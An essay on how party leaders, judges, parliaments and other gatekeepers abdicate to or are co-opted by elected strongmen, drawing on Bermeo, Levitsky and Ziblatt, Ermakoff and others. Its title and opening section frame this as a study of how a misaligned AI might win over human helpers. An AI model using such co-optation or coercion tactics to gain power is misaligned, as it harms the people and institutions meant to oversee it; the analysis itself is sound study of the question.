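# How elites give way to elected strongmen, and whether an AI could win them over in the same way

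## Who are the gatekeepers, and what counts as abdication or co-optation?

Democratic backsliding happens when people who already hold state power weaken the institutions that sustain democracy, such as fair elections, independent courts and a free press. For much of the twentieth century the threat came from soldiers, but more recently it has come from elected aggrandizers, leaders who win office by election and then remove the limits on their power step by step. Examples include Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey.

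At each step, these leaders had help from people who were in a position to refuse but instead voted yes, ruled in the leader's favour, paid up or kept quiet. Political scientists use the term gatekeepers for people or bodies whose refusal could keep a leader from gaining or extending power. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might need human helpers for similar reasons, and the political record is the obvious place to look for how anyone wins gatekeepers over.

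### Why the gradual route needs other people

The usual name for the method, executive aggrandizement, comes from Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). She defines it as elected executives weakening the checks on their power one by one, through institutional changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge them. In a coup, soldiers or other state elites illegally try to remove the sitting executive. In an executive coup, or self-coup, the executive stays in office but breaks the constitution all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Aggrandizement also keeps the executive in office, but it is slower and uses legal channels. Each change is put to some kind of vote or decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate for it. Bermeo counted five executive coups in the 1990s and, among democracies between 2000 and 2013, only one,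 in Niger.

But a leader who works by statute needs a legislature to pass the statute and a court that won't strike it down. He also needs money for the next campaign, and coverage friendly or timid enough that voters do not punish him. Bermeo's account of Ecuador under Rafael Correa shows how many people have to cooperate. At Correa's urging, a newly elected assembly forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its functions. Voters approved a constitution that the legislature could amend by a two-thirds majority. Correa's party won 73 percent of the seats in 2013, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine also wanted a supermajority, and tried to get it by inducing deputies to switch sides.

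Silence helps the leader as much as votes do. Bermeo observes that changes to district boundaries or electoral commissions are too technical to draw crowds into the street, and that the leader can dismiss judges or journalists who object as special interests. Haggard (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, draws on sixteen cases and also counts the slow pace of change among the causes of backsliding, because it divides and disorients the opposition.

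Gatekeepers cannot explain everything, because voters and the leader's own competence also matter. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) separates "vertical" constraints, which come from the electorate, from "horizontal" ones, which come from other elite actors such as courts, party leaders and media outlets. Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly won 82 percent in a referendum, and Bermeo writes that aggrandizement takes place where a majority in favour of it is already taking root. In the paired cases that *Democracy in Trouble* compares, democracies survived where the incumbent made major blunders and miscalculations. Gatekeepers still matter because a court or a coalition partner can sometimes stop a measure outright, which no single voter can do, and because gatekeepers have a large say in which candidates voters get to choose from and what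 they hear about them.

### What each group can withhold

The four main groups hold different things that an aggrandizer wants, and they hold them at different times.

| Gatekeeper | Before the leader takes office | After the leader takes office |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | Nomination, endorsement, a place in a coalition | Votes for laws, appointments and constitutional amendments; protection from impeachment |
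| Business owners | Campaign money, public endorsement | Further money, cooperation with official projects, silence about abuses |
| Judges | Little, beyond rulings on who may stand and who won | Rulings that uphold new laws and decrees or that convict opponents |
| Media owners | Interviews and coverage as a normal candidate | Favourable coverage, silence about scandals, the dismissal of critical journalists |

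Among the gatekeepers, party leaders have the most power, and they have it early. Capoccia (2001), in *Defending democracy*, compared five European democracies that faced large extremist parties between the world wars. In Czechoslovakia and Finland extremists held about a third of the seats in the main chamber, and in Belgium just under a quarter. All three democracies survived, while those of Italy and Germany broke down. Capoccia attributes much of the difference to what he calls border parties, the mainstream parties that were closest to the extremists and losing voters to them. Governments had a stable majority and could act against the extremists only where the border parties stayed with them rather than defecting in search of votes or a better coalition. The comparison makes the survivors look somewhat better than they should, because after November 1932 the Nazis and Communists together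 held just over half the seats in the German parliament, so border parties could not have given the government a stable majority there.

Once the leader is in office, party leaders still control the votes in the legislature. Journalists and civic groups can resist, but Persuasion's *Telltale Signs of Democratic Backsliding* points out that their resistance may not be enough because they do not control the legislature.

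When one group accepts an extremist, the others become more likely to follow, so an early refusal does more to stop him than a later one. The Harvard political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt describe the sequence in *Die Banalität des Autoritarismus* (2024), a book extract published in Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik. Prominent politicians first give the extremist their tacit backing. News organisations then start to treat him as an ordinary politician and invite him for interviews, business people consider giving money, and consultants who used to avoid him return his calls.

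Judges differ from the other gatekeepers because most of their power to block a leader begins only when there are laws and decrees for them to review. That power can also end quickly. According to Bermeo, a 2010 referendum in Turkey gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law increased the justice minister's control over the body that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Media owners can be vulnerable through government contracts. Many Turkish outlets belong to holding companies that depend on such contracts, and during the Gezi Park protests of 2013 more than eighty journalists lost their jobs.

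### Four reasons for giving way

A gatekeeper abdicates by choosing not to use a power to block the leader, which also lends the leader legitimacy. The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff uses the word more narrowly, for a group's formal surrender of its own power. Co-optation means winning a gatekeeper's support or silence with a benefit that depends on the leader. Coercion means winning compliance by threatening a loss. The terms overlap because "abdication" describes what the gatekeeper does, while "co-optation" and "coercion" describe how the leader brought it about. If the leader made no offer or threat, only "abdication" applies. Sincere agreement is none of these, because a person who thinks the measure is right gives up nothing by letting it through.

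Marin, an invented judge, is one of nine on a constitutional court. The president has signed a law that lets him appoint the entire electoral commission. Marin votes to uphold the law.

Perhaps she agrees with it. For twenty years she has written in her opinions that appointments belong to the executive. The best check is how she ruled when the other side governed. If she upheld the same power for a president she disliked, she deserves the benefit of the doubt.

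Or she thinks the law is unconstitutional, and nobody has offered her anything or threatened her. She expects to lose seven to two, tells herself that parliament will deal with it, and signs an opinion holding that the court has no jurisdiction. This is abdication without co-optation or coercion. An unpublished draft dissent would be evidence of it, and so would a sudden interest in procedure from a judge who used to decide such cases on their merits. A similar case in which her colleagues split four to four would provide better evidence. If she strikes the law down when her vote decides the case, she probably held back before because she thought dissent was futile.

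In a third version, the judge is co-opted. The presidency of the court falls vacant in the spring, the leader fills it, and a minister has mentioned her name. To test for this, one would compare the timing of these events with her vote, and then look at how her colleagues voted. Judges about to retire, who have no promotion to gain, should vote against the law more often than ambitious judges with the same record.

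Coercion might take the form of tax inspectors opening a file on the firm of a judge's husband a month before a hearing. If they close the file soon after she rules, and if they left alone the families of judges whose votes were already safe, it is hard to believe the timing was a coincidence. According to *How will we know when we have lost our democracy?* (2025), an opinion essay in The Salt Lake Tribune, tax offices, regulators and the police are the ordinary tools of today's elected autocrats.

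All four Marins cast the same vote, and the published ruling might read the same in every case. A simple piece of theory helps to show where they differ. In the general model that Grillo and colleagues use to compare theories of backsliding, a "restrainer" such as a judge decides whether to oppose the leader's initiative. If she does nothing, it passes. If she opposes it, she pays a cost *c*, and the initiative fails with probability *q*. Write *D* for how much worse off she would be if the initiative passed than if it failed. Opposition is then worthwhile when

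*q* × *D* > *c*.

Suppose *D* is 10, *q* is 0.2 and *c*, the abuse and lost friendships that dissent would bring, is 1. Opposing the law is worth 2 to Marin, which is more than *c*, so she dissents. If she likes the law, *D* is zero or below and she has no reason to dissent. If she thinks her dissent has only a 5 percent chance of stopping the law, opposing it is worth 0.5, so she doesn't dissent. She also gives way if dissenting would lose her a promotion worth 3 or bring a tax inquiry that would hurt her by 3, since either raises *c* from 1 to 4.

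So the promise and the threat come out identical, which shows how hard it is to tell them apart from behaviour alone. They differ in what the leader has to do next. He must deliver a promised reward to everyone who complied, but he has to carry out a threat only against those who refused.

In real cases, the evidence is usually thinner than in invented examples, and the motives are mixed. An offer may never be spoken, because a judge can see who got promoted last time. Testimony doesn't help much either, because, as Levitsky and Ziblatt note, politicians who tolerate extremists often persuade themselves that they are only doing what they must to get ahead. In February 2021, after the House of Representatives had impeached Donald Trump over the attack on the Capitol, forty-three Republican senators voted to acquit him. Mitch McConnell, their leader, voted to acquit even though he said that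 Trump was "practically and morally responsible". Levitsky and Ziblatt (2023), in *Democracy’s assassins always have accomplices*, read the vote as a clear chance to keep Trump from returning to office, which the senators declined to take. McConnell's stated ground was that the Senate could not try a president who had already left office. His words show that he did not approve of Trump's conduct, but we can't tell from them whether the legal argument was his real reason for acquitting.

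Leaders often combine a reward and a threat in the same offer. In July 2000, two months after taking office as president of Russia, Vladimir Putin invited twenty-one leading oligarchs to the Kremlin. According to Levitsky and Ziblatt's book extract, he told them he would not look into how they had acquired their wealth as long as they stayed out of politics. This was a favour, because almost all of them had broken laws while getting rich, but it was also a threat, because the state had largely ignored such offences in the 1990s. Most of them accepted. Boris Berezovsky, whose television channel went on criticising the government, lost his media business and fled abroad. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the richest man in Russia, went on funding opposition parties and spent a decade in prison.

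### Loyal, semi-loyal and disloyal politicians

An older vocabulary classifies politicians by their conduct rather than their motives. It comes from the Spanish political scientist Juan Linz's 1978 study of how democracies break down. *Linz (1978) Crisis, Breakdown and Re-equilibration* (2009), a set of reading notes on the book, describes disloyal actors as those who want to end the democratic regime and loyal actors as those who want to preserve it. A semi-loyal politician professes democracy but tolerates or works with those who attack it. The notes also record the claim that a democratic regime can survive as long as the disloyal parties lack an absolute majority in votes or seats. This makes semi-loyal politicians important, because disloyal parties without a majority need help from someone respectable.

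Condemning extremists on the other side is easy, so Levitsky and Ziblatt look at how politicians treat those on their own. Loyal democrats expel them, refuse to endorse or work with them, condemn their violence, and if necessary join rival parties against them. In the 1930s Sweden's largest conservative party cut off its 45,000-member youth organisation for admiring Hitler. The French right did much worse in the same period. On 6 February 1934 rioters, including members of right-wing militias, tried to force their way into parliament, and seventeen people died. Leading members of the Republican Federation, the main conservative party, praised the rioters or played down the attack, then obstructed the inquiry. By contrast, when civil guards took the Spanish parliament hostage in February 1981, politicians from the communists to former supporters of the Franco dictatorship denounced them and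 marched together in Madrid, and the plotters went to prison.

Levitsky and Ziblatt connect the French conservatives' behaviour in 1934 to their acquiescence in Nazi rule six years later. They may be right about the conservatives, but French democracy fell to an invading army, so the case is a poor test of what semi-loyalty does on its own.

Levitsky and Ziblatt attribute this behavior to careerism. They argue that many of the politicians who preside over a democracy's collapse are "less opposed to democracy than indifferent to it", and are trying to keep a job or get a better one. This is plausible but incomplete, because careerists also have reason to care about their future power, which an aggrandizer threatens. In *Global Challenges to Democracy*, Roberts, Bunce and colleagues quote the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who thought the central difficulty of political power was its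 "increasing returns to scale", meaning that whoever wins power can use it to gain an advantage in the next contest. A party leader who supplies the votes for the first law faces a stronger president when the second arrives, and a judge who upholds new appointment rules may lose her seat under them. Gatekeepers tend to be well informed and well advised, and they have more to lose to an unchecked ruler than almost anyone. Many of them still help a leader who will later be able to dominate them.

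## Why do party leaders ally with a politician who threatens democracy?

Many party leaders who helped a strongman into office expected to control him. Their own parties were losing votes, and they thought they could use his popularity while keeping power for themselves. In the opening chapter of *How Democracies Die*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2018) call such an arrangement a "fateful alliance" and trace the rise of Mussolini, Hitler and Chávez to it.

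Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that every democracy has potential demagogues, some of whom will be popular, and that the outcome depends mostly on whether the established parties keep them out of power. Loyal democrats do this by expelling extremists on their own side and refusing to work with them. To help parties identify whom to exclude, Levitsky and Ziblatt propose four warning signs: a politician rejects the rules of democracy, denies that his opponents are legitimate, tolerates violence, or seems ready to restrict his opponents' civil liberties. Even one sign is cause for concern. Hitler and Chávez had each led a failed coup, and Mussolini had a paramilitary force, the Blackshirts, so the people who helped them could hardly claim they didn't know the danger. Orbán's early supporters could make that claim, because he had governed democratically from 1998 to 2002.

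### Three bargains

In the spring of 1921 Giovanni Giolitti, Italy's prime minister for the fifth time, could not form a solid majority in parliament. He called an early election for May and put Mussolini's Fascists on his own electoral list, alongside Liberals and Nationalists, because he wanted their mass appeal. The alliance made the Fascists respectable. The list won less than 20 percent of the vote and Giolitti resigned, but the Fascists won 35 of the 535 seats. In October 1922, with some 30,000 Blackshirts threatening violence, King Victor Emmanuel III invited Mussolini to become prime minister. Most of the Blackshirts reached Rome only after the invitation. Giolitti approved of the appointment, and the stock market rose sharply.

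Germany's parliament had not produced a governing majority since March 1930, so President Paul von Hindenburg used a constitutional power to choose chancellors himself. Three had failed by January 1933. One of them, Franz von Papen, joined other conservatives in proposing Hitler, whom they despised but who had the mass support they lacked. Under their plan, Hitler would be chancellor, Papen would be his deputy, and conservatives would fill most of the cabinet. Hindenburg appointed Hitler on 30 January. Papen assured a doubter that within two months they would have pushed Hitler so far into a corner "that he'll squeal". Less than two months after the appointment, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament.

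Rafael Caldera, a former president of Venezuela, was 76 and politically finished when Chávez, a junior officer, tried to overthrow the government in February 1992. That night Caldera told an emergency session of congress that it was hard to ask people to make sacrifices for a democracy that could not feed them. The speech revived his career. He left the party he had founded and won the presidency in 1993 as an independent, while Chávez was in prison awaiting trial for treason. In 1994 Caldera dropped the charges, as he had promised in his campaign. Levitsky and Ziblatt think a trial followed by a pardon would have done less harm, because dropping the charges immediately made a failed coup leader a plausible candidate.

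The Venezuelan deal was much looser than the German one. Caldera gained a popular cause and Chávez gained his freedom, but Caldera seems to have had no plan for controlling Chávez. He took Chávez for a passing fad, and said years later that "nobody thought that Mr. Chávez had even the remotest chance of becoming president."

The three newcomers also took office in different ways. Mussolini had won a seat in parliament, but a hereditary king made him prime minister. Hitler led the largest party in parliament, though it never won a majority in a free election, and he was appointed chancellor by Hindenburg, who had beaten him in the 1932 presidential election. Papen had also become chancellor by appointment and had almost no electoral mandate. Caldera and Chávez both won presidential elections, Chávez with a majority of the vote in December 1998. So a handful of men in Rome and Berlin could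 have refused to put Mussolini and Hitler in office, whereas voters chose Chávez more than four years after Caldera had helped him. A lot happened in those years, so Caldera is harder to blame for the result than Hindenburg.

### When the bargain looks worth making

Imagine a party leader who will lose power unless he allies with a popular newcomer. Call losing 0, allying and keeping control +10, and allying and losing control −20. If *p* is the chance of keeping control, the alliance is worth

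10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20,

which is above zero only when *p* is more than two thirds. At even odds the alliance is worth −5. These numbers are made up, but any leader who thinks that losing control would be twice as bad as keeping it would be good needs to be fairly sure of himself.

Overconfidence can lead a party leader into such an alliance. Suppose the true chance of control, *p*, is 40 percent and the leader believes it is 80. He expects the alliance to be worth +4, but it is worth −8. Papen was confident because Hitler had only two other Nazis in the cabinet and Hindenburg could dismiss him. But one of the two, Hermann Göring, also took charge of Prussia's interior ministry, which gave him control of the police in Germany's largest state. Counting cabinet seats was a poor way to estimate *p*, because the offices a newcomer receives affect how easy he is to control.

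A leader can also make the alliance knowing the risk. Most of the damage from losing control falls on other people, such as opponents who go to prison and voters who never see another fair election. If only 5 of the 20 points fall on the leader himself and he ignores the rest, the alliance is worth 15*p* − 5 to him, and he accepts whenever his chance of keeping control is above one third. At the true chance of 40 percent, he gains 1 point on average, while the alliance still loses 8 points on average when everyone's losses are counted. Better information would have stopped Papen if he was overconfident, but it wouldn't stop a leader who ignores the harm to others.

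Competition among insiders can also lead them to ally with the newcomer. Levitsky and Ziblatt point out that whoever embraces him first can use his supporters to outmanoeuvre rivals in the establishment. A leader who expects a rival to make the alliance can't count on a payoff of 0 from refusing. If his payoff from being left out is −10, he should ally whenever 30*p* − 20 exceeds −10, which again puts the threshold at one third. Papen was in roughly this position, since General Kurt von Schleicher, a former friend, had replaced him as chancellor in December 1932. Two conservatives can each seek an alliance with the newcomer even if both would prefer to keep him out.

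This calculation doesn't describe Caldera's mistake very well. He misjudged whether Chávez would ever have enough power to need controlling, and someone who thinks the chance of that is near zero wouldn't go on to estimate *p*.

### Parties that refused

Belgium's Catholic Party faced a similar choice. In the 1936 election two authoritarian parties, the Rexists under Léon Degrelle and a Flemish nationalist party, took almost 20 percent of the vote. Degrelle had come from the right edge of the Catholic Party, and a traditionalist faction wanted a right-wing alliance that included him. The leadership barred members from cooperating with the Rexists and screened its candidates for sympathisers. King Leopold III persuaded the main parties, the Catholics, Socialists and Liberals, to form a coalition. When Degrelle stood against the prime minister, Paul van Zeeland, in a 1937 by-election, all three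 parties backed van Zeeland, and Degrelle lost.

Refusing the alliance took discipline, but the Catholics did not have to give up office. The king's coalition kept a Catholic-backed prime minister in place, so refusing was worth much more to them than 0. The German conservatives had no such majority coalition available.

Finland's conservatives at first accommodated the Lapua Movement, which appeared in 1929 and wanted to destroy communism by any means necessary. The governing Agrarian Union found the movement useful, so it agreed to deny communists their political rights, as the movement demanded, and tolerated its violence. P. E. Svinhufvud, a conservative whom the movement's leaders regarded as one of their own, became prime minister in 1930 and offered them two cabinet posts. The movement went on to abduct more than a thousand Social Democrats. In late 1930 most of the Agrarian Union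 joined the Social Democrats and others in a Lawfulness Front against the violence. The movement backed a failed putsch in 1932, and Svinhufvud, by then president, eventually banned his former allies. Levitsky and Ziblatt count this as successful gatekeeping, and in the end it was. But Svinhufvud had made an offer much like Giolitti's, and he could take it back because the movement never held the top office.

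In Austria's 2016 presidential election, the candidate of the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) lost in the first round. The runoff was between Norbert Hofer of the far-right Freedom Party and Alexander Van der Bellen, a former leader of the Greens. The ÖVP's chairman, its defeated candidate and dozens of its mayors endorsed Van der Bellen, who won by about 300,000 votes. In exit polls, 55 percent of ÖVP supporters said they had voted for him, and 48 percent of all his voters said they had done so to stop Hofer. Nobody knows how many would have voted for him without the endorsements. The ÖVP had little to lose by opposing Hofer, because it was already out of the race and the Austrian presidency is largely ceremonial. A year later, when a real share of power was at stake, it formed a government with the Freedom Party.

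### Did the authors pick cases that fit?

In the book's examples, alliances mostly end in disaster and refusals mostly end well. But the examples were chosen to illustrate an argument, so they are weak evidence of how often alliances end badly. Estimating that would require looking at newcomers who joined an alliance and stayed under control, and at refusals that failed.

Democracy has survived many alliances of this kind, and many refusals to ally have failed to keep such politicians out of power. Austria's coalition with the far right collapsed in 2019, and democracy there survived. Kaufman (2025) notes in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* that by 2024 far-right parties had joined or led governments in Italy, the Netherlands and Finland. None of these countries is on his list of 24 backsliding democracies, although the list runs only to 2024 and damage can take longer to show. In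 Venezuela, the two established parties dropped their own candidates shortly before the 1998 election to back a single opponent of Chávez, but Chávez won easily. In the United States in 2024, Kamala Harris tried to unite core Democrats and moderate Republicans in defence of democracy. According to Kaufman, Republicans made up almost exactly the same share of her voters as they had of Joe Biden's in 2020.

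Parties also refuse more readily to ally with an extremist party when the danger is small. Kaufman describes a trade-off over time. While an illiberal party is weak, its opponents lose little by shutting it out, but they can't yet tell how dangerous it is and have little reason to band together. By the time the threat is obvious, the party has more to offer partners, and the mainstream parties closest to it are the most tempted. The Rexists and their Flemish counterparts together had almost 20 percent of the vote, while the Nazis alone had about a third in November 1932, so some of what looks like the effect of refusing must be the effect of facing a weaker opponent. Capoccia's comparison of interwar democracies is better evidence because all the countries in it faced large extremist parties, but it covers only five countries.

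The containment story explains how some of the worst alliances came about, but it doesn't show that most alliances with extremists end this way. A party leader who brings an extremist into a coalition today may have a better chance of keeping control than Papen did. The cases support a narrower warning against giving an extremist the top job.

### The Republican Party from 2016 to 2026

Republican leaders had less power to refuse Donald Trump than Giolitti had to refuse Mussolini or Papen had to refuse Hitler. Since the 1970s, primary voters have in effect chosen presidential nominees, and in 2016 they nominated Trump over the objections of much of the party establishment. Party leaders could still withhold their endorsement in the general election, as Mitt Romney, the 2012 nominee, did. But Paul Ryan and Mitch McConnell, who led the party in the House and the Senate, endorsed Trump, and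 Ryan kept his endorsement even after publicly calling one of Trump's remarks about a judge racist. In Austria that same year, leading conservatives campaigned for a Green presidential candidate to keep a far-right candidate from winning.

At first the bargain seemed to work for Republicans in Congress, who got a large tax cut and three Supreme Court justices. But they lost control of the party. *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, by Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, cites Trump as an example of a leader who captures a strong existing party instead of building his own.

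The Senate trial of February 2021 gave Republican leaders a chance to keep Trump from returning to office, because the Senate could have followed a conviction with a simple-majority vote barring him from future office. Conviction needed 67 votes and received 57, including seven from Republicans. The Republicans who voted to acquit were no longer hoping to control a president. But a senator who expected Trump to fade from politics, as Caldera had expected of Chávez, still had little reason to anger the party's voters, especially when one more vote to convict would have changed the outcome only if nine other senators had also switched.

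McConnell pointed out at the time that the courts could still hold Trump to account, but they were slow. Kaufman writes that federal prosecutors followed standard procedure and did not charge him until 2023. In July 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that presidents have immunity for official acts, and neither federal case came to trial before Trump won the election that November. Brazil moved faster against Jair Bolsonaro, who had tried to undermine its 2022 election. It barred him from politics for eight years, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

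Republicans have since lost both chambers of Congress, in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats flipped seven Republican Senate seats to reach at least 54 and were heading for about 255 seats in the House, according to an Associated Press estimate reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). In Texas, Trump backed the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, over the sitting Republican senator, John Cornyn. Paxton became the candidate and lost to a Democrat (Outlook India, *US Midterm Election Results 2026*, 2026). A Republican senator could therefore lose the primary by crossing Trump or the general election by pleasing him. Independence from Trump didn't guarantee re-election either, since Susan Collins of Maine, one of the seven Republican senators who had voted to convict Trump, also lost.

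The party had not broken with Trump by the morning after the defeat. House Speaker Mike Johnson said it would keep working "to make America great again", according to International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026). Trump said he would accept the results. From January the House can impeach him without Republican votes, but the 54 Democratic senators would still need 13 Republicans to convict him. Republican senators therefore remain the gatekeepers, and the leader they would have to stand up to is weaker than he was a month ago.

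### Is it really the elites?

Levitsky and Ziblatt reject the idea that party leaders only follow their voters. They note that neither the Fascists nor the Nazis came close to a majority in a free election, and that in a 1998 survey 60 percent of Venezuelans said democracy was always the best form of government, against 53 percent in Chile, which has stayed democratic. But a Venezuelan could give that answer and still vote for Chávez, who did not campaign as a dictator. *Authoritarianism Here?*, an American Affairs essay on what an authoritarian United States would look like, makes the opposing case that in Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey a popular leader won a decisive election before changing the system, and had to stay popular while changing it.

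The most thorough defence of the elite view, *Democracy Erodes From the Top* (Bartels, 2020), analyses almost 350,000 survey interviews conducted in 23 European countries between 2002 and 2019. Bartels looked for the surge of anger that people often blame for Europe's populists, but found that public opinion had mostly been stable. Trust in parliaments and satisfaction with democracy had hardly changed, and the average attitude to immigration had warmed from 5.3 to 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 10.

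He then looked at the two countries where democracy had deteriorated most visibly. Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote in 2010, after a recording in which the Socialist prime minister admitted that his government had lied "in the morning" and "in the evening". In a 2009 survey, people who felt close to Fidesz were conservative but no more dissatisfied with democracy than anyone else. The party had not campaigned on a new constitution, but the electoral system gave it just over two thirds of the seats, enough to write one. In Poland, the Law and Justice party won a majority of seats in 2015 with 37.6 percent of the vote, after a campaign that kept its more combative figures out of sight. Hardship doesn't explain that result either, since *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding*, a study of twelve countries, describes Poland's economic record before 2015 as enviable.

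Bartels makes a good case that Hungarians and Poles did not vote for autocracy. His case that elites failed as gatekeepers is weaker, because the elites he blames are largely the same leaders who expanded their own power. Orbán already led a major party in 2010, and no other politician let him into power the way Papen did Hitler. The people who could have stopped him were his own deputies. Bartels also thinks the ruling parties in both countries stayed in office because living standards rose, which means voters were willing to overlook what their governments were doing.

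In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) used an experiment with 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018 to test how much voters will overlook a candidate's undemocratic positions. Each respondent made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature, whose party, policies, age, profession and other traits varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, for instance that a governor from his party should ignore rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. Holding such a position lowered a candidate's support by 11.7 points, from 50 percent to 38.3. When the candidates' parties and policies were combined as they typically are in real elections, the loss was only 3.5 points, so a candidate heading for 54 percent would still win.

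Party loyalty accounts for much of this. When a Democrat faced a Republican, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate if neither candidate held an undemocratic position, and 54.8 percent did if their own party's candidate held one. The drop of 8.3 percentage points equals 13.1 percent of those who had chosen their own party's candidate. Democrats and Republicans behaved similarly, and both punished the other party's candidates more for undemocratic positions. Primaries offer limited help because the voters who would punish an undemocratic Republican most severely are Democrats, who can't vote in Republican primaries in most states.

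The results of an experiment with invented candidates might not hold for real ones, so Graham and Svolik also studied a 2017 special election for Congress in Montana. One candidate assaulted a journalist the day before the election, after most people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared postal votes with election-day votes in each precinct and found that voters crossed party lines to punish him only in politically moderate precincts. Voters do throw parties out, as they did in the 2026 midterms, but many of those voters named the cost of living as a main concern.

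If voters rarely punish their own side for attacking democracy, as these results suggest, then party leaders have to keep dangerous candidates out. But the same leniency means that leaders can ally with such a candidate and keep most of their voters. The experiment doesn't show whether those voters would have deserted the candidate if their own leaders had told them to, as the Austrian mayors did.

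There is also a way around party leaders altogether. From fifteen countries, Riedl and colleagues distinguish four pathways of backsliding:

- In **legislative capture**, the leader's own disciplined party or coalition passes the laws that remove the checks on him. Hungary, Poland, Turkey and India are examples.
- In **plebiscitary override**, a popular president without a majority uses referendums to bypass the legislature, as in Venezuela and Ecuador.
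- In an **executive power grab**, he bypasses both the legislature and the voters. Kais Saied of Tunisia did this in 2021, when he closed parliament.
- In **elite collusion**, established politicians share power among themselves at the citizens' expense. In Nicaragua this opened the way for Daniel Ortega's return to the presidency in 2007.

The paper's countries were chosen to illustrate the pathways, so the number on each path doesn't show how common it is, though the paper treats legislative capture as the usual one. Kaufman's figures are consistent with that. Of 22 backsliding governments he examined, 20 won an absolute majority in the legislature at some point. Among the 13 countries where leaders with similar leanings took office but failed to subvert the system, only 3 had such a majority. A leader with his own majority can do without the kind of help Giolitti gave, as long as his own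 deputies support him.

Plebiscitary override is the hardest pathway for the gatekeeper theory to explain, because it doesn't require any party leader's vote. Chávez took office with about a third of the seats in the legislature and Correa with none. Chávez used a referendum and an elected constitutional assembly to push the legislature aside, and Correa later did the same. But Riedl and colleagues point out that both presidents needed their supreme courts to allow the assemblies, and that the opposition parties in both countries neither opposed the first referendum nor coordinated in the elections that followed.

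Chávez also needed allies once he was in power. In 2007 he lost a referendum that would have let presidents run for re-election indefinitely. A revived student movement had campaigned against him, but he had also left mayors and governors out of the proposal, so his local allies had no particular reason to get their voters to the polls. Two years later he extended the proposal to mayors and governors, and voters approved it.

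## Why have parliaments voted to give up their own powers?

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 through a deal among a few conservatives, but he could not rule without parliament until it consented. It did so on 23 March, with votes from parties that had upheld the republic for years. On 10 July 1940 the French parliament also voted to hand over its powers, to Marshal Philippe Pétain. In both countries, members voted in public, after long discussion, for a text that would make them unnecessary.

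In *Ruling Oneself Out*, Ermakoff (2008) compares the two votes to find out why a group would commit "collective abdication", his term for surrendering power and declaring the surrender legitimate. A group that loses a fight is still an opponent, but one that abdicates makes what he calls a "statement of irrelevance" about itself (quoted in *Non-action in times of catastrophe*, a review of the book).

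### The votes in Berlin and Vichy

The Enabling Act would give Hitler's government four years in which it could change even the constitution without the Reichstag, the German parliament. Such a bill needed a two-thirds majority. After the election of 5 March, the Nazis held 288 of the 647 seats and their conservative coalition partners held 52, so Hitler needed votes from other parties. He negotiated with the Centre Party, a Catholic party with 73 deputies. He made it promises in return for its consent, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Ermächtigungsgesetz angenommen*.

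The bill passed by 444 votes to 94. The Centre, the Bavarian People's Party and the small German State Party voted for it, and only the Social Democrats voted against. Lernhelfer's *Gegen das Ermächtigungsgesetz*, a German study guide, counts 538 deputies present. The 81 Communists were in jail or in hiding, and 26 Social Democrats were also absent.

The Centre may not have been able to stop the bill alone. The constitution required the votes of two thirds of the deputies present, which on that day meant 359. If all 73 Centre deputies had voted no and no one else had changed sides, the bill would still have passed with about 370 votes. It would have failed if the 19 deputies of the Bavarian People's Party had also voted no. If all 647 elected deputies had been present, the Centre could have blocked the bill without the Bavarians, because 370 votes would have been only 57 percent of the total.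 The arrests had therefore weakened the Centre's veto before its deputies met to discuss whether to use it.

According to an information sheet from the German Bundestag, the bill would have had its two thirds even if the Communists had been able to vote, provided everyone else's votes stayed the same. The sheet also says that people still dispute whether the act met the constitution's requirements. The sociologist Howard Kimeldorf, in *Social Science as If History Mattered* (2010), describes the procedure in both countries as open and democratic. That overstates how open and democratic it was in Berlin, where the deliberation was real but the government had locked up some of the people entitled to take part.

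A few weeks after the German army defeated France, French deputies and senators met in the casino at Vichy. They voted 569 to 80, with 20 abstentions, to give Pétain full powers and let him write a new constitution. The new regime later imprisoned some of the 80, including Léon Blum, a former prime minister.

Ermakoff combined archival research with statistical analysis and a formal model to try to establish what individual politicians believed when deciding how to vote. For the Centre, he had minutes, letters, diary notes and newspapers, as well as the deputies' later accounts. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, collected justifications that former deputies gave between 1934 and 1984, some of them in several versions written years apart. These later accounts are weaker evidence than what the deputies wrote in March 1933, because many of them returned to politics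 after the war and had good reason to remember themselves as frightened or deceived.

### Fear, error and sympathy

On the day of the vote, Nazi activists outside the opera house where the Reichstag was meeting shouted that there would be trouble if they did not get full powers. Ermakoff argues in *Abdication and political collapse*, a 2018 Politika essay that restates much of his argument, that fear does not explain the vote. He points out that the Social Democrats were in more danger than the Centre, yet every one of them who could attend voted no. They still had something to lose by voting no, since some of them thought that abstaining might leave room for an accommodation with the regime. He adds that the effect of a threat depends on how people interpret it, and that some people treat it as a reason to resist.

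The Social Democrats faced the same threat and voted no, so fear alone did not produce a yes vote. But it may still have been needed to win the Centre's votes, because the same threat can affect two parties differently if only one of them thinks it has a way out. The Social Democrats could hardly expect much mercy however they voted, whereas a Centre deputy who had heard Hitler's promises could hope that voting yes would bring some safety.

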